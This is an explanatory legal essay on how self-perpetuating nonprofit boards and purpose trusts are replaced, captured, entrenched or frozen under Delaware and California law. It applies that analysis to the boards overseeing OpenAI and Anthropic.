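# How boards without shareholders are replaced, captured or entrenched, and what this means for AI labs

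## Boards that choose their own successors

The members of a self-perpetuating board elect their own successors. Most nonprofit boards work this way, electing new members or re-electing current ones, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *Starting a Nonprofit*. The arrangement is old and rarely attracts notice in hospitals, private universities and charitable foundations, but it now matters for artificial intelligence because two of the leading AI developers each have a board of this kind above them. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit corporation, appoints all the directors of the company that makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints most of the directors of the company that makes Claude. Each body exists to hold a very valuable business to a stated mission. How well it can do so depends on who its members are, how they were chosen, and whether anyone can remove them.

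### A company without its shareholders

In an ordinary company the directors answer to the shareholders. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which gives the company's reasons for departing from this arrangement, starts by listing what ties directors to shareholders. Shareholders elect directors, may remove them, and may sue them for breach of their fiduciary duties (the duties of loyalty and care that people owe when they manage something for others). Directors often receive part of their pay in shares, so they gain and lose money along with the shareholders. An investor who thinks the board is failing can also buy more shares to gain votes, or win over other shareholders, and put up rival candidates.

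Without shareholders, unless the founders give someone else a vote, nobody outside the boardroom has one, nobody can buy one, and almost nobody can sue. The law professor Evelyn Brody described the result as "agents without principals", meaning people whose job is to act for someone else, but whom nobody else can instruct or dismiss. George Dent, a corporate law scholar, wrote that so long as nonprofit directors obey the law, "they need only satisfy themselves". *Members as Monitors*, a comment in the Columbia Law Review that quotes both, compares nonprofit boards, which normally face no outside voters, with the board of Snap, the company behind Snapchat, which issued shares without votes in 2017. Investors complained, and major stock indexes excluded the company.

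The difference between companies and nonprofits can be overstated. Before the 1980s, small investors held most American shares and were too scattered to supervise boards. *Members as Monitors* likens a nonprofit without members to a company of that period. Large institutions have since bought up the shares, and they have the staff and votes to put pressure on a board, but nonprofits have gained no comparable monitors.

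### The nonprofit corporation and the purpose trust

Founders who want a body with no owners have two main forms in US law. One is the nonprofit corporation, which can have voting members in place of shareholders. Delaware, the legal home of both OpenAI and Anthropic, applies its company statute to nonprofits by reading "stockholders" as "members". But members are optional, and most charities have none. In a member-less nonprofit, only the directors vote.

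OpenAI began with a board that chose its own successors. Its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with the California attorney general, includes its founding papers. The certificate of December 2015 rules out capital stock and members, and irrevocably dedicates the corporation's property to its charitable purposes. The bylaws don't quite match the certificate, because they make the serving directors the corporation's "members", with the exclusive right to elect and remove directors. In practice, the directors choose the board either way. The form lists three directors, Christopher Clark, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, so under those bylaws only those three could elect or remove directors.

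The other form is a trust. In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for a beneficiary, who can take them to court if they misuse it. A purpose trust serves a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries. Susan Gary's *Business Succession Planning Using a Purpose Trust* (Duke University, 2023) explains how one can own a business. The trustee has legal title to the shares. A management committee directs the trustee in major decisions, including the election of the company's board, and a "trust protector" watches both for departures from the purpose. Anthropic's version has five voting trustees. The company chose the first five. After that, the serving trustees appoint new ones, much as a hospital's directors choose their successors, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, outside lawyers who helped design the trust.

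Neither trust ownership nor nonprofit incorporation forces a board to pick its own successors. At the John Lewis Partnership, a British retailer owned by a trust, employees elect a council and the council elects the board. The German engineering firm Bosch has a similar structure, but there ten steward-owners, four of them current Bosch executives, control most of the votes and select new members of their own group for five-year terms. Under § 31E-8-804 of the *West Virginia Nonprofit Corporation Act*, as published by FindLaw, a corporation without members "may" have a self-perpetuating board. Founders presumably often choose self-perpetuating boards because every other electorate (employees, family, donors) has interests of its own.

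### Why founders give up ownership

The usual reason for this structure is to prevent an owner from selling the company and its mission with it. In *Earth is now our only shareholder*, Chouinard (2022) explained why he gave away Patagonia, the outdoor clothing company he had founded. He could have sold it and donated the money, but he could not be sure that a new owner would keep its values or its staff. He could have listed it on the stock market, but he thought even well-meaning public companies face too much pressure for short-term gain. Gary compares a purpose trust with an employee stock ownership plan, in which a trustee holds company shares to fund the employees' retirement. That trustee may have a legal duty to accept a high enough offer for the company. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries whose financial interest could create such a duty.

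The AI developers had a further reason, which was to serve people other than shareholders. OpenAI's founders said in their launch statement that they wanted "to build value for everyone rather than shareholders" (quoted in Fortune, 2015). Anthropic made a longer argument based on externalities, which are costs and benefits that fall on people outside a transaction. Customers and suppliers can bargain with a company, but the general public cannot, though it would bear much of the harm from a catastrophic misuse of AI. Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit with a stated public benefit. It objected that this form permits directors to weigh the public interest but makes them answerable only to stockholders. It therefore wanted someone with no financial stake in the company to have votes.

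Such bodies can arguably also run businesses well. Hwang and Lund (2025) argue that a strong purpose can partly replace shareholder monitoring, because it aligns employees and restrains managers, and that the absence of shareholders makes an enterprise more stable. Bosch, which has invested heavily in research without pressure from outside shareholders, fits the theory. But the theory mostly explains why certain nonprofit businesses have thrived, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025) warns that insulation from shareholders can also lead to inefficient operations. It is also doubtful that AI developers resemble the businesses where the model has worked, because they need so much capital. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, argues that the leading labs must keep raising money and so, whatever their legal structure, end up resolving tensions in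 favour of financial interest.

Founders can give up ownership of a company and still control it. Fortune (2022) objected to the praise for Patagonia, arguing that the Chouinards had given away the profits but kept a strong hold on the company. Patagonia itself says that the family elects and oversees the leadership of the trust that has all the votes, which supports Fortune's point.

### Replacement, capture, entrenchment and freezing

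Five trustees control a hypothetical ferry company, and their purpose is to put safe crossings ahead of profit. Four terms describe what can happen to them.

- Replacement is a change of the people on the board, by lawful election, settlement, court order or pressure to resign. The ferry company's lenders refuse to renew a loan until three trustees step down, and the two who remain elect three others.
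- Capture is a state in which the board keeps its powers but uses them for someone whom it ought to check. All five trustees stay in office, but each hopes for a consulting contract from the ferry company's chief executive, and they approve every winter timetable he proposes.
- Entrenchment is a state in which nobody can remove the sitting members even when they fail. Three trustees stop reading the safety reports and re-elect one another every year. The two who object lose each vote three to two.
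- Freezing is a state in which nobody can use or adapt the mandate, because of vacancies, deadlock or text that nobody can amend. The trust deed requires four votes to cancel a sailing. Two seats are empty, the three remaining trustees cannot agree on whom to elect, and the ferry leaves in a storm.

Replacing directors is how entrenchment ends, but it is also a common way for a board to be captured. If the lenders in the example get to name the three newcomers, the board may look the same on paper but serve the lenders from then on.

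Protecting a board against one of these problems tends to make another more likely. A rule that stops investors from dismissing trustees makes capture harder, but it also protects trustees who have stopped doing their job. A high voting threshold for changing the mandate protects it from opportunists but makes it hard to adapt when circumstances change. Some founders add an override, which lets others, such as a supermajority of investors, amend or end the body without its consent. Anthropic's trust had one in its 2023 terms, and Morley and colleagues call it "a kind of failsafe". It reduces entrenchment, but it gives power to investors, whose interests the trustees must weigh against the public's.

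Directors can keep re-electing each other without breaking the law. A reader asked Nonprofit Issues, an advice site, about a publicly funded charity in their town whose directors voted for each other year after year. The site answered that a self-perpetuating board may certainly do so.

### How such a board controls an AI company

A share normally combines a claim on profits with a vote, but a company's charter can separate the two. At Patagonia, a purpose trust has 2% of the stock and all of the votes, while an environmental nonprofit has the other 98% and no votes (Patagonia, *Kicking off its next 50 years, the company is “going purpose”*, 2022). This separation lets a board with little or no capital choose the directors of a very large company. Eldar and Orberg (2026) count power over board appointments, alongside a majority of the votes, among the usual ways a nonprofit controls a for-profit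 company. A guardian body is a board or trust that holds power over a company in order to protect its mission. Its safety mandate is the legal duty or stated purpose that obliges it to put safety or humanity's benefit ahead of profit.

The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are the two main cases. The Foundation holds a special class of shares, Class N, in the PBC that runs OpenAI's business. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), those shares give the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, along with the power to remove them, and only the Foundation's board can decide to give the shares up. Anthropic's trust holds Class T shares, which have no economic rights but elect a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker,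 2026) reports that this majority is four of seven; a company of the founders controls the votes for the other three. The two bodies differ more in their financial stakes than in their voting power. The Foundation also owned 26% of OpenAI's business when the new structure took effect in October 2025, a stake then worth about $130 billion by the figures in OpenAI's *Our structure*, whereas Anthropic designed its trust for people with no financial interest in the company.

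These companies still have shareholders, and Anthropic describes its trust as "a different kind of stockholder". Someone can still vote out the company's directors, but the guardian body has nobody above it. Its power is mostly indirect. Anthropic's trustees choose the people who decide whether to release a model, and Anthropic expects its board, not the trust, to make the important decisions. The Foundation also has a more direct tool, a safety committee that can halt releases. Kevin Frazier, a University of Texas law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, called the selection of five such trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

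### Why charities answer to the attorney general

Charities have no shareholders to oversee their boards, so part of that role falls to the state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, who is elected in most US states. A charity serves the public, or some broad part of it, so no particular person has a claim that differs from everybody else's. If every member of the public could sue over every decision, a charity might spend its funds on lawyers. States therefore mostly deny private people standing, the legal right to bring a particular case, and leave the attorney general to act for the public. California's statute gives its attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting charitable assets. It also covers nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California, which is why it applies to the OpenAI Foundation, a Delaware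 corporation.

David Schizer, a law professor, judges possible overseers by whether they have the incentive, information and influence to do the job. *Members as Monitors* applies his test to nonprofits. Beneficiaries often have the incentive and information but no standing to sue. A federal court in Washington let a group of patients sue a nonprofit hospital in the 1970s, but other courts have mostly declined to follow that decision. Donors care how a charity spends their gifts, but they want different things and have no formal authority. Attorneys general have influence but rarely the incentive or information. They often lack staff too. In one survey of US states and territories, 31% of jurisdictions had at most one full-time employee enforcing charity law.

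A purpose trust need not be a charity, so its founders may have to name who can enforce it. Anthropic's 2023 trust agreement gave the right of enforcement to the company and to groups of stockholders who had held enough of its shares for long enough. Those who could take the trustees to court were therefore mostly people the trustees were meant to check.

### What the evidence can show

Statutes and trust codes determine who may elect or remove board members, or sue, when an organisation's governing documents contain no rule, but they do not show whether anyone uses these powers. Mathematical models of committees that elect their own members show where a committee ends up, given what its members want and how they vote, but not whether real trustees want those things. Court cases and regulators' interventions show which powers officials have used and how bad things had become before they acted.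 They are a skewed sample because they include only disputes that somebody with standing chose to pursue.

The AI companies' own documents are the best source on formal powers at those companies, above all a stock market prospectus, because investors can sue over false statements in one. But companies choose much of what they publish. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) noted in October 2026, shortly before the prospectus, that the agreement governing Anthropic's trust was not public. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, points out that OpenAI has not publicly described which decisions count as "safety and security" decisions, so outsiders cannot tell how far the Foundation's approval rights reach.

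Case histories show what governing documents leave out. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its authority to dismiss the chief executive. Four days later he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. No one could have predicted that from the bylaws. There are few such cases, though, and the participants still dispute what happened in this one. Surveys and statistics cover thousands of boards, but most belong to ordinary charities, and hardly any of those have had to refuse something to investors with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake.

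## How corporate law fills, empties and contests board seats

A nonprofit's founders usually set out how board seats are filled and vacated in the certificate of incorporation, or charter, which is filed with the state, and in the bylaws, which contain the detailed internal rules. State corporation law supplies defaults for whatever the founders left out, plus a few rules they cannot change. The law of the state of incorporation applies, so Delaware law governs who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board even though the Foundation works in California. California has its own code for charities formed there, which treats a failing board differently.

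### Directors who double as members

Delaware now requires every corporation without shares to have members. Before 2010, many nonprofits had never specified who their members were, so they arguably had none, and it was doubtful whether anyone had validly elected their boards. Zeberkiewicz and Rohrbacher (2011), whose law firm helped draft the amendments that fixed this, explain the changes in *New Day for Nonstock Corporations*. A corporation that has no members still exists, and its otherwise valid acts stand. If neither the charter nor the bylaws identify the members, § 102(a)(4) treats whoever may vote for the board as the members (Delaware Code, *Formation*). On a self-perpetuating board, those people are the directors. OpenAI's founding bylaws, which make the directors the members, therefore only spelled out the default.

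Section 114 gives members most of the powers that stockholders have in a company, so the directors have two sets of powers, with different procedures for each.

- As a board, they need a quorum (the minimum attendance for a valid decision) of a majority of all the seats, including vacant ones. They can act without a meeting only if every director consents in writing. Bylaws can lower the quorum to a third of the seats, and a nonprofit's charter can lower it further.
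- As members, they need only a third of the members present. A majority of all the members can also act by signing a consent, with no meeting and no advance notice, unless the charter forbids it.

So a majority of directors who would need a meeting to act as the board may be able to act without one as the members. Founders who write careful rules for board meetings can easily overlook this.

California law has much the same result, though it starts from the opposite point. Section 5310 of its Corporations Code allows a charity to have no members. The board's approval is then enough wherever the law would otherwise require the members', and the directors hold the rights that members would have had. The parallel rule for religious corporations, in Public.law's *Corporations Code section 9310*, works the same way.

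### Terms and vacancies

Delaware sets no maximum term for nonprofit directors. Under § 141, in the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, a director serves until a successor takes office, unless the director resigns or loses the seat first. This rule, called holdover, keeps an organisation from losing its board because somebody forgot to hold an election, but it also keeps directors in office if they never hold one. When a board misses an election day set by its bylaws, any member may ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to order the vote (§ 215). In a nonprofit without members, only the directors who missed the election can ask.

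Under § 5220, California limits directors of a charity without members to terms of six years, or one year if the governing documents don't set a length. This is a weak check because directors can re-elect one another indefinitely, and holdover applies in California too.

The two states' defaults matter most when seats are vacant, because a board short of members may lack a quorum. If electing new directors required a quorum, such a board could never fill its seats. Section 223 of the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* allows a majority of the directors still in office to fill vacancies, even if those directors are too few for a quorum. A sole remaining director may fill all of them. The same rule covers new seats, so a majority with the power to change the number of seats can enlarge the board and choose the new directors.

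California also allows this but requires more procedure. Under Public.law's *Corporations Code section 5224*, when the directors in office are fewer than a quorum, they can fill seats by unanimous written consent, by majority vote at a meeting for which everyone received or waived proper notice, or by the decision of a sole remaining director. A dissenting director can therefore block written consent and must receive notice of a meeting unless they waive it. Delaware's default doesn't guarantee these protections to directors who act as members.

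The charter or bylaws can override both rules. For instance, a founder could require an outside body to fill the vacant seats whenever fewer than half the directors remain.

### Removal

Allen Matkins' *The General Corporation Laws 25th Amendment* (2018), a law firm's commentary, explains that a California company's board generally may not remove one of its own members, because that power belongs to the shareholders. When there are no shareholders or outside members, the power falls to the other directors. Public.law's *Corporations Code section 5222* allows a majority of the directors then in office to remove a colleague without cause, so they need not prove or even state a reason. Nonprofit Law Blog advises boards that use this power to leave reasons out of the minutes. That is sound legal advice, but outsiders who later read the minutes may not learn why a critic left.

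Delaware has no separate removal rule for nonprofits without members. Section 141(k) lets a majority of those entitled to vote for directors remove any director, or all of them, with or without cause. On a self-perpetuating board, the voters are again the directors. Five members of a nine-person board could therefore remove another director by signing a consent that he or she sees only afterwards.

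This gives a dissenter on a member-less board less protection than one on a company board. Delaware lets founders add protection by dividing the board into up to three classes whose terms end in different years. Unless the charter provides otherwise, members may then remove a director only for cause. Zeberkiewicz and Rohrbacher confirm that both the classes and the removal rule apply to nonprofits. The rule protects a director who has stopped attending meetings as much as one who objects to an unsafe product, until the term ends or someone proves cause.

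Under § 5221, a California board may also declare a seat vacant if a court has found the director to be of unsound mind or in breach of statutory duties, or if the director has a felony conviction. It may also do so if the director no longer meets a qualification that applied when the term began, but in that case only directors who meet every qualification themselves may vote, according to a Justia copy of the code.

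Courts in both California and Delaware can remove directors. In California, the superior court may remove a director in a single suit for fraud, dishonesty, gross abuse of authority or breach of certain duties, and may bar the director from re-election for a time (§ 5223, via Justia). A single fellow director or the attorney general can bring the suit. In Delaware, the Court of Chancery can remove a director under § 225(c) only after the director has been convicted of a felony connected with their duties or a court has issued a judgment that they were disloyal to the corporation. The Court of Chancery must then find that the director acted in bad faith and that removal is necessary to avoid irreparable harm.

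Only the corporation, or a member suing on its behalf, can ask for that second step. It is unclear whether a nonprofit's members have any right to sue on its behalf. Zeberkiewicz and Rohrbacher write that the 2010 amendments did not create one, and they cite cases suggesting that for charities the attorney general's power is exclusive.

### When the whole board resigns

A Delaware director may resign at any time by written or electronic notice, and nothing in § 141 stops the last one from doing so. If the board is empty, § 223 lets any officer or member call a members' meeting or ask the Court of Chancery to order an election. But § 223 is written for a corporation that still has members, and if the directors were the only members, none remain. An officer could presumably still go to court, but the judge would have to decide who could vote, and the statute gives no obvious answer.

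In a catastrophe such as war, a nuclear disaster or an epidemic, if too few directors can attend a meeting, the officers present count as directors, in order of rank, until there is a quorum (§ 110). This is sensible for an ordinary charity. But a guardian body's officers may also work for the company that its board is meant to check, so the rule could put the wrong people in charge in just the kind of emergency a safety mandate is meant for. Emergency bylaws can name other people in advance. A sudden mass resignation almost certainly doesn't count as a catastrophe.

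In California, a charity's director may not resign without notifying the attorney general if the resignation would leave the charity with no duly elected director in charge, according to Justia's *CA Corp Code § 5226* (2011). The rule requires only notice, so it doesn't force anyone to keep serving. It dates from 1978, and Counsel Stack's *California § 5226* shows no later amendment. If all the directors of a charity without members resign, die or become incompetent, § 5220 allows any "party in interest" to ask the superior court to appoint new ones.

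### Rewriting the charter and bylaws

A nonprofit's directors can change its charter themselves, while a company's directors usually need a shareholder vote. Under § 242(b)(3), in the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, the board adopts a resolution, a majority of all the directors votes for it, and the amendment takes effect on filing. Members have no say unless the charter gives them one. The Delaware General Assembly's 2026 revision of § 242, *House Bill No. 353*, did not change this rule. The bylaws are even easier to change when the directors are also the members, because § 109 gives that power to the members.

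The legislature had a practical reason for the rule. Zeberkiewicz and Rohrbacher point out that a nonprofit's membership can be as vague as everyone interested in beautifying a city's parks, and nobody could establish whether a majority of them had voted. But the rule also applies when a founder wrote the charter specifically to bind later directors. Unless the charter adds further protection, five directors on a nine-seat board can loosen the terms that limit them. Charity law, enforced by the attorney general, still restricts what they may do with charitable assets.

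Three kinds of clause can stop them.

A supermajority clause might require seven of nine directors to approve a change to the mission. Under Delaware's § 242(b)(4), a simple majority cannot get around the clause by deleting it first, because deleting it takes the same seven votes. But if a few remaining directors get to fill the empty seats, they can choose people who will supply the seven votes.

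Requiring an outsider's consent is stronger, because directors cannot vote themselves into the outsider's role. In Delaware, a charter may require a class of members to approve any amendment, even if that class has no vote in board elections. Founders could give this kind of membership to a university or a panel of scientists. A consent clause that protects only the mission article might leave directors free to delete the clause itself, so it should also cover its own repeal.

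California lets the articles or bylaws name someone who is neither a director nor a member and whose written approval the board needs to change them. The State Bar of California (2009) raised the question of what should happen if that person dies or does not respond. Under the California Legislature's *AB 1233* (2009), unless the documents provide otherwise, the approval requirement lapses if the outsider has died or ceased to exist, or does not answer a written proposal in the time allowed. This prevents an absent outsider from blocking changes indefinitely, but founders who want a lasting veto should give it to an institution that will continue to exist and respond on time.

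Notice to the state is the weakest of the three, though it may bring in someone with power to act. Delaware requires anyone who asks for a custodian for a charity to send the attorney general a copy of the request within a week, but Zeberkiewicz and Rohrbacher stress that the attorney general need not act on it. The California Attorney General's regulations on notices cover more events, citing the sections on court removal, provisional directors, the last director's resignation and contested elections. California also requires the attorney general's advance written approval for the most drastic amendment, which turns a charity that has assets into a business corporation (§ 5813.5).

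### How an interim board gets its authority

An interim director usually has no separate legal status. Someone who joins a board for six months to steady it normally has the same vote, duties and powers as any other director, and so helps choose the permanent board. Interim directors can join a board in three ways.

Outgoing directors can elect their own successors. This is the smoothest route because the corporation is never without a lawful board. In Delaware, section 223(d) lets directors who resign as of a future date vote on who will fill their seats, and the vote takes effect when they leave. California also allows a successor to be chosen before a resignation takes effect. Directors forced out by critics may therefore choose their own replacements, unless someone has negotiated the names with them.

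A court can appoint a custodian or an extra director, but only in narrow circumstances. In Delaware, § 226 lets the Court of Chancery appoint a custodian on a member's application when the members are too divided to elect successors, when a divided board threatens the organisation with irreparable injury and the members cannot end the division, or when the corporation has abandoned its business. The custodian runs the organisation and ordinarily may not wind it up. California's provisional director has a smaller role. Under § 5225, the superior court can add an impartial person to a board that has an even number of directors and is equally split, to vote until the deadlock ends. Both remedies are for boards that cannot decide, so a unanimous board that has abandoned its mission doesn't qualify for either.

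Regulators, litigants or departing directors may also agree in a settlement on a list of people to run the organisation for a while. Neither state's vacancy rules seat a director merely because a contract names one, so the sitting directors normally still have to elect the people on the list, or a judge has to order it. The settlement gives the directors their reason to elect these people, and the parties can go back to court if the directors break the agreement.

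Calling directors "interim" does not set a firm end date. Because of holdover, a director appointed for six months remains in office after that until there is a successor, and if the interim directors are the whole board, they decide when that happens. Delaware lets a director sign a resignation that takes effect on a given date or event. But § 141(b) expressly allows an irrevocable resignation only where it depends on the director's failing to win a specified vote for re-election, which suggests that a director might be able to withdraw one tied to a date. A bylaw that abolishes the seat on that date, and that can be changed only with outside consent, looks safer.

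### If the election was invalid

An interim board may sign contracts, hire a chief executive and elect permanent directors before a judge finds that its own election broke the bylaws. Voiding everything it did would make it unsafe to deal with any board in transition, while undoing nothing would reward people who seize seats unlawfully, so both states compromise.

Under Delaware's § 225, any director or member may ask the Court of Chancery to rule on an election, appointment, removal or resignation. The court can decide who holds the office or order a new vote. Before 2010, nonprofit directors arguably could not bring such a suit. While a case is pending, the court often restricts the people in office to routine business, so fewer decisions may need to be undone later.

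For decisions already taken, courts have long protected outsiders who dealt in good faith with de facto directors, meaning people who appeared to hold office. In Delaware, § 204 also lets a corporation ratify an act, including an election of directors, that was defective because nobody properly authorised it, and § 205 lets the Court of Chancery validate or invalidate such acts. Both sections apply to nonprofits under § 114(c)(3), although most of their subchapter does not. Ratification requires somebody with a valid claim to be the board, and if no one has such a claim, the question goes to the court.

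California relies more on a deadline. Under § 5617, a director can ask the superior court to decide whether an election was valid, and the court may order a new one. But § 5527 gives challengers nine months to sue, after which the law conclusively presumes that the election was valid unless there was fraud. An interim board in California that goes nine months without a lawsuit is therefore fairly secure, even if its first meeting lacked proper notice.

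### A nine-seat board loses six directors

In a hypothetical case, a nonprofit with no outside members controls a company. The nonprofit's bylaws fix its board at nine seats, and its charter and bylaws otherwise follow the legal defaults. Six directors resign in one week, each with immediate effect, leaving three.

The quorum is five, so the board could still do ordinary business after the fourth resignation but not after the fifth. The three who remain cannot approve a budget, vote the nonprofit's shares or amend the charter. In Delaware, they can't avoid the quorum requirement by all signing a written consent. The Court of Chancery held in *Applied Energetics v. Farley* (2020) that a sole remaining director could not use one to act without a quorum. The text of California's § 5211 leads to the same result, since it allows written consent for ordinary business only if the directors in office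 make up a quorum.

The three remaining directors can, however, fill the six empty seats. In Delaware this takes a majority of the three, so two of them can choose all six new directors. If they first elected two allies, the board would have five members and could resume ordinary business that afternoon, with a majority of four to one. After the other four elections, the third director might be outvoted eight to one. The two can do the same in California at a properly notified meeting, but not by written consent, which the third director can block by refusing.

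The wording of the resignations matters. If the six had resigned effective the following Friday, Delaware law would have let all nine directors vote on the successors, and the departing six would have outvoted the other three.

In Delaware the three may also be able to act as members and amend the bylaws to reduce the board from nine seats to three. Two directors would then be a quorum, and nobody new would need to join. The wording of §§ 109, 141 and 215 doesn't seem to prevent this, although a charter that fixed the number of seats would. A judge might still undo the change under the Delaware Supreme Court's 1971 rule, which Zeberkiewicz and Rohrbacher cite, that "inequitable action does not become permissible simply because it is legally possible".

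A California charity's board can fall into breach of § 5227 by losing directors. The section allows no more than 49% of the directors serving to be "interested", meaning that in the past year the charity has paid them or a close relative for work other than serving as a director. A board of nine with two paid staff members complies. If six of the other directors leave, the staff members make up two of the remaining three and the board is in breach. Its transactions remain valid, but a court may order the election of additional directors.

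Very few people could ask a judge to intervene during that week:

| Who | Delaware | California |
|---|---|---|
| One of the three remaining directors | Can contest an election, removal or resignation (§ 225). Can ask for a court-ordered election because fewer than half the seats are filled (§ 223). Can seek a custodian, but only if the directors are deadlocked (§ 226). | Can contest an election (§ 5617) or sue to remove a colleague for fraud or gross abuse (§ 5223). Cannot get a provisional director, because three is an odd number (§ 5225). |
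| An officer who is not a director | Only if the officer's own title is in dispute, or if no directors remain. | Can complain to the attorney general that the charity is breaking the election rules (Public.law's *Corporations Code section 6216*). |
| The attorney general | Receives a copy of any application for a custodian. Other powers come from charity law. | Can sue to remove directors, or join a suit that someone else brings (§ 5223). |
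| Donors, employees, or investors in the company below | No role in these sections. | Only if no directors remain, and only if the court accepts them as a "party in interest" (§ 5220). |

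## How trust law replaces and polices the trustees of a purpose trust

A non-charitable purpose trust has no beneficiaries who can sue its trustees, and usually the attorney general can't sue them either. For much of the past two centuries, English and American courts mostly refused to enforce such trusts, reasoning that trustees whom nobody can sue don't really have duties. Founders who wanted a purpose trust therefore needed a statute that allowed it.

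The Uniform Trust Code, a model statute that most US states have adopted with changes, provides one in § 409. Delaware has not adopted the Code. Its own rule, § 3556 of Title 12, matters more here because Anthropic's trust is a Delaware trust.

### Who can take the trustees to court

Both statutes rely on an enforcer, a person who can sue the trustees if they depart from the purpose. The founder can name an enforcer in the trust document, and a court can appoint one if there is none. The Minnesota Legislature's *Noncharitable Trust Without Ascertainable Beneficiary* is a typical state version of § 409.

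The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 103* rewrote § 3556 in August 2025, for existing trusts as well as new ones. Unless the trust document provides otherwise, an enforcer is now a fiduciary, and anyone with an interest in the purpose "other than a general public interest" may ask the Court of Chancery to appoint or remove one. The broader the purpose, the fewer people are likely to pass that test. Workers would probably pass it if a trust existed to keep their factory in a particular town. But everybody has much the same interest in making AI safe for humanity, so perhaps nobody qualifies under a trust with that purpose. Employees of the AI company might still petition, and the court would have to decide whether they qualify.

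The trust document may also give the enforcer, or somebody else, exclusive standing to sue. The law firm Morris Nichols, in its *Delaware Trust Act 2025 Legislative Update* (2025), presents this as a way to make clear who may sue. Such a clause keeps out meddlers, but a founder could also use it to give the only right to sue to someone who will never use it, such as the company's own lawyer. Section 3303(b), in the Delaware Code's *Chapter 33. Administrative Provisions*, allows the founder to sue, but the text doesn't make clear whether an exclusive-standing clause would override that right.

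Attorneys general have almost no role unless the trust is charitable. Section 110 of the Uniform Trust Code gives them the rights of a beneficiary only in charitable trusts. Delaware's procedure for ending small trusts treats the state's attorney general as an interested person only if the trust is charitable (§ 3542, in the Delaware Code's *Chapter 35. Trusts*). In Illinois, when beneficiaries choose a new trustee, the attorney general must receive notice only if the trust has a charitable interest, according to FindLaw's *Vacancy in trusteeship; appointment of successor*. An attorney general might still argue that a trust for humanity's benefit is charitable in substance, whatever its founders called it. That argument would be hard to win if the trustees must also weigh the interests of a company's stockholders.

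### When a trustee's seat is empty

Under § 704 of the Uniform Trust Code, a vacancy arises when a trustee dies, resigns, loses the position or turns it down (Montana Legislature, *Vacancy in trusteeship*, 2023). Nobody has to fill it while at least one trustee remains, unless the trust document requires it. Utah law lets the remaining trustees carry on and decide by majority (Utah Legislature, 2025).

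If no trustee remains, the choice of a successor goes to whoever the trust document names, then to the beneficiaries acting unanimously, then to a court. Section 110 gives the enforcer of a purpose trust the rights of a beneficiary. So if the document names no one, a sole enforcer can apparently choose the trustees they are meant to police. Courts can also add a trustee without a vacancy. In Colorado, the judge need only consider the addition necessary for the trust's administration (Public.Law, *C.R.S. Section 15-5-704*).

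Delaware's newest rule on trustee vacancies doesn't fit purpose trusts well. Section 3327A, in force since July 2026, applies when a trust has a vacancy and no workable way to fill it. Morris Nichols' *Delaware Trust Act 2026 Legislative Update* (2026) reports that the people with the power to appoint a successor all too commonly refuse to act or cannot be found, so a trustee who wants to leave is stuck. If the trust document requires an appointment or no trustee is left, the section treats these people as having declined once they have done nothing for 60 days after being told of the vacancy. The choice then passes to the beneficiaries, but a purpose trust usually has none. The 2025 act adapted the sections on settlements and on amendments by consent to trusts without beneficiaries, but the 2026 act did not do the same for vacancies.

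That leaves two routes. The founder, the enforcers and anyone else with an interest can appoint a trustee by written agreement under § 3338, without a judge. Otherwise, someone has to go to the Court of Chancery. Under § 3501 of the Delaware Code, the court can appoint a person to exercise a trust power if its holder is mentally ill, beyond the court's reach or possibly dead, and the trust's purposes are in danger. The section doesn't cover a healthy trustee within the court's reach who fails to act. If no trustee were left, the court would very probably appoint one anyway, under the old principle that a trust does not fail for lack of a trustee.

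A trust can get into trouble well before it loses its last trustee. Suppose the ferry company's five trustees elect their own successors and otherwise follow Delaware's defaults, without the four-vote rule.

- With five trustees in office, three votes decide. With three in office, two decide.
- With two, both must agree, a rule that the Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill 297* (2026) made explicit. Either can now block the cancellation of a sailing, and either can block the election of a third trustee.
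- With one, that trustee decides everything alone and can fill the other four seats with friends.

So the trust is most likely to freeze with two trustees, and easiest to capture with one.

Trustees cannot leave as easily as directors, which makes a sudden collapse less likely. If a Delaware trust document provides for successors but doesn't mention resignation, a trustee must give 30 days' written notice to resign. If it provides for neither, the trustee needs a formal agreement among those involved or the approval of the Court of Chancery, which may appoint a temporary fiduciary to protect the property.

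### Removing a trustee who won't leave

Section 706 of the Uniform Trust Code lets a founder, a fellow trustee or a beneficiary (and so an enforcer) ask a court to remove a trustee. The grounds are:

- a serious breach of trust;
- a lack of cooperation among trustees that substantially impairs the trust's administration;
- unfitness, unwillingness or persistent failure to run the trust effectively, if removal best serves the beneficiaries;
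- a substantial change of circumstances, or a request by all the main beneficiaries, if removal serves all the beneficiaries, fits the trust's purposes and a suitable successor is available.

The last two refer to the interests of beneficiaries, so for a purpose trust a judge would have to substitute the purpose for those interests.

Delaware's § 3327 lists similar grounds for removal, including hostility between trustees that threatens efficient administration. The founder or any other "officeholder" may petition, and the court may act on its own initiative. Since the 2025 act, enforcers have counted as officeholders, so they can seek a trustee's removal and can be removed themselves.

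But a Delaware founder can exclude most of these rules in the trust document. Section 3303(a) lets the document vary the grounds for removal, but the document cannot stop a court from removing a trustee for wilful misconduct. The Delaware Code defines that as malicious conduct, or conduct designed to defraud or to seek an unconscionable advantage, and expressly excludes gross negligence and recklessness. Under a document drafted this way, the three ferry trustees who stopped reading the safety reports would be safe from removal, even if a ferry sank. Founders may have a good reason for such a clause, since it stops a hostile investor from suing to remove trustees over every disputed judgment. It also entrenches trustees about as firmly as the law permits.

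### Changing the trust itself

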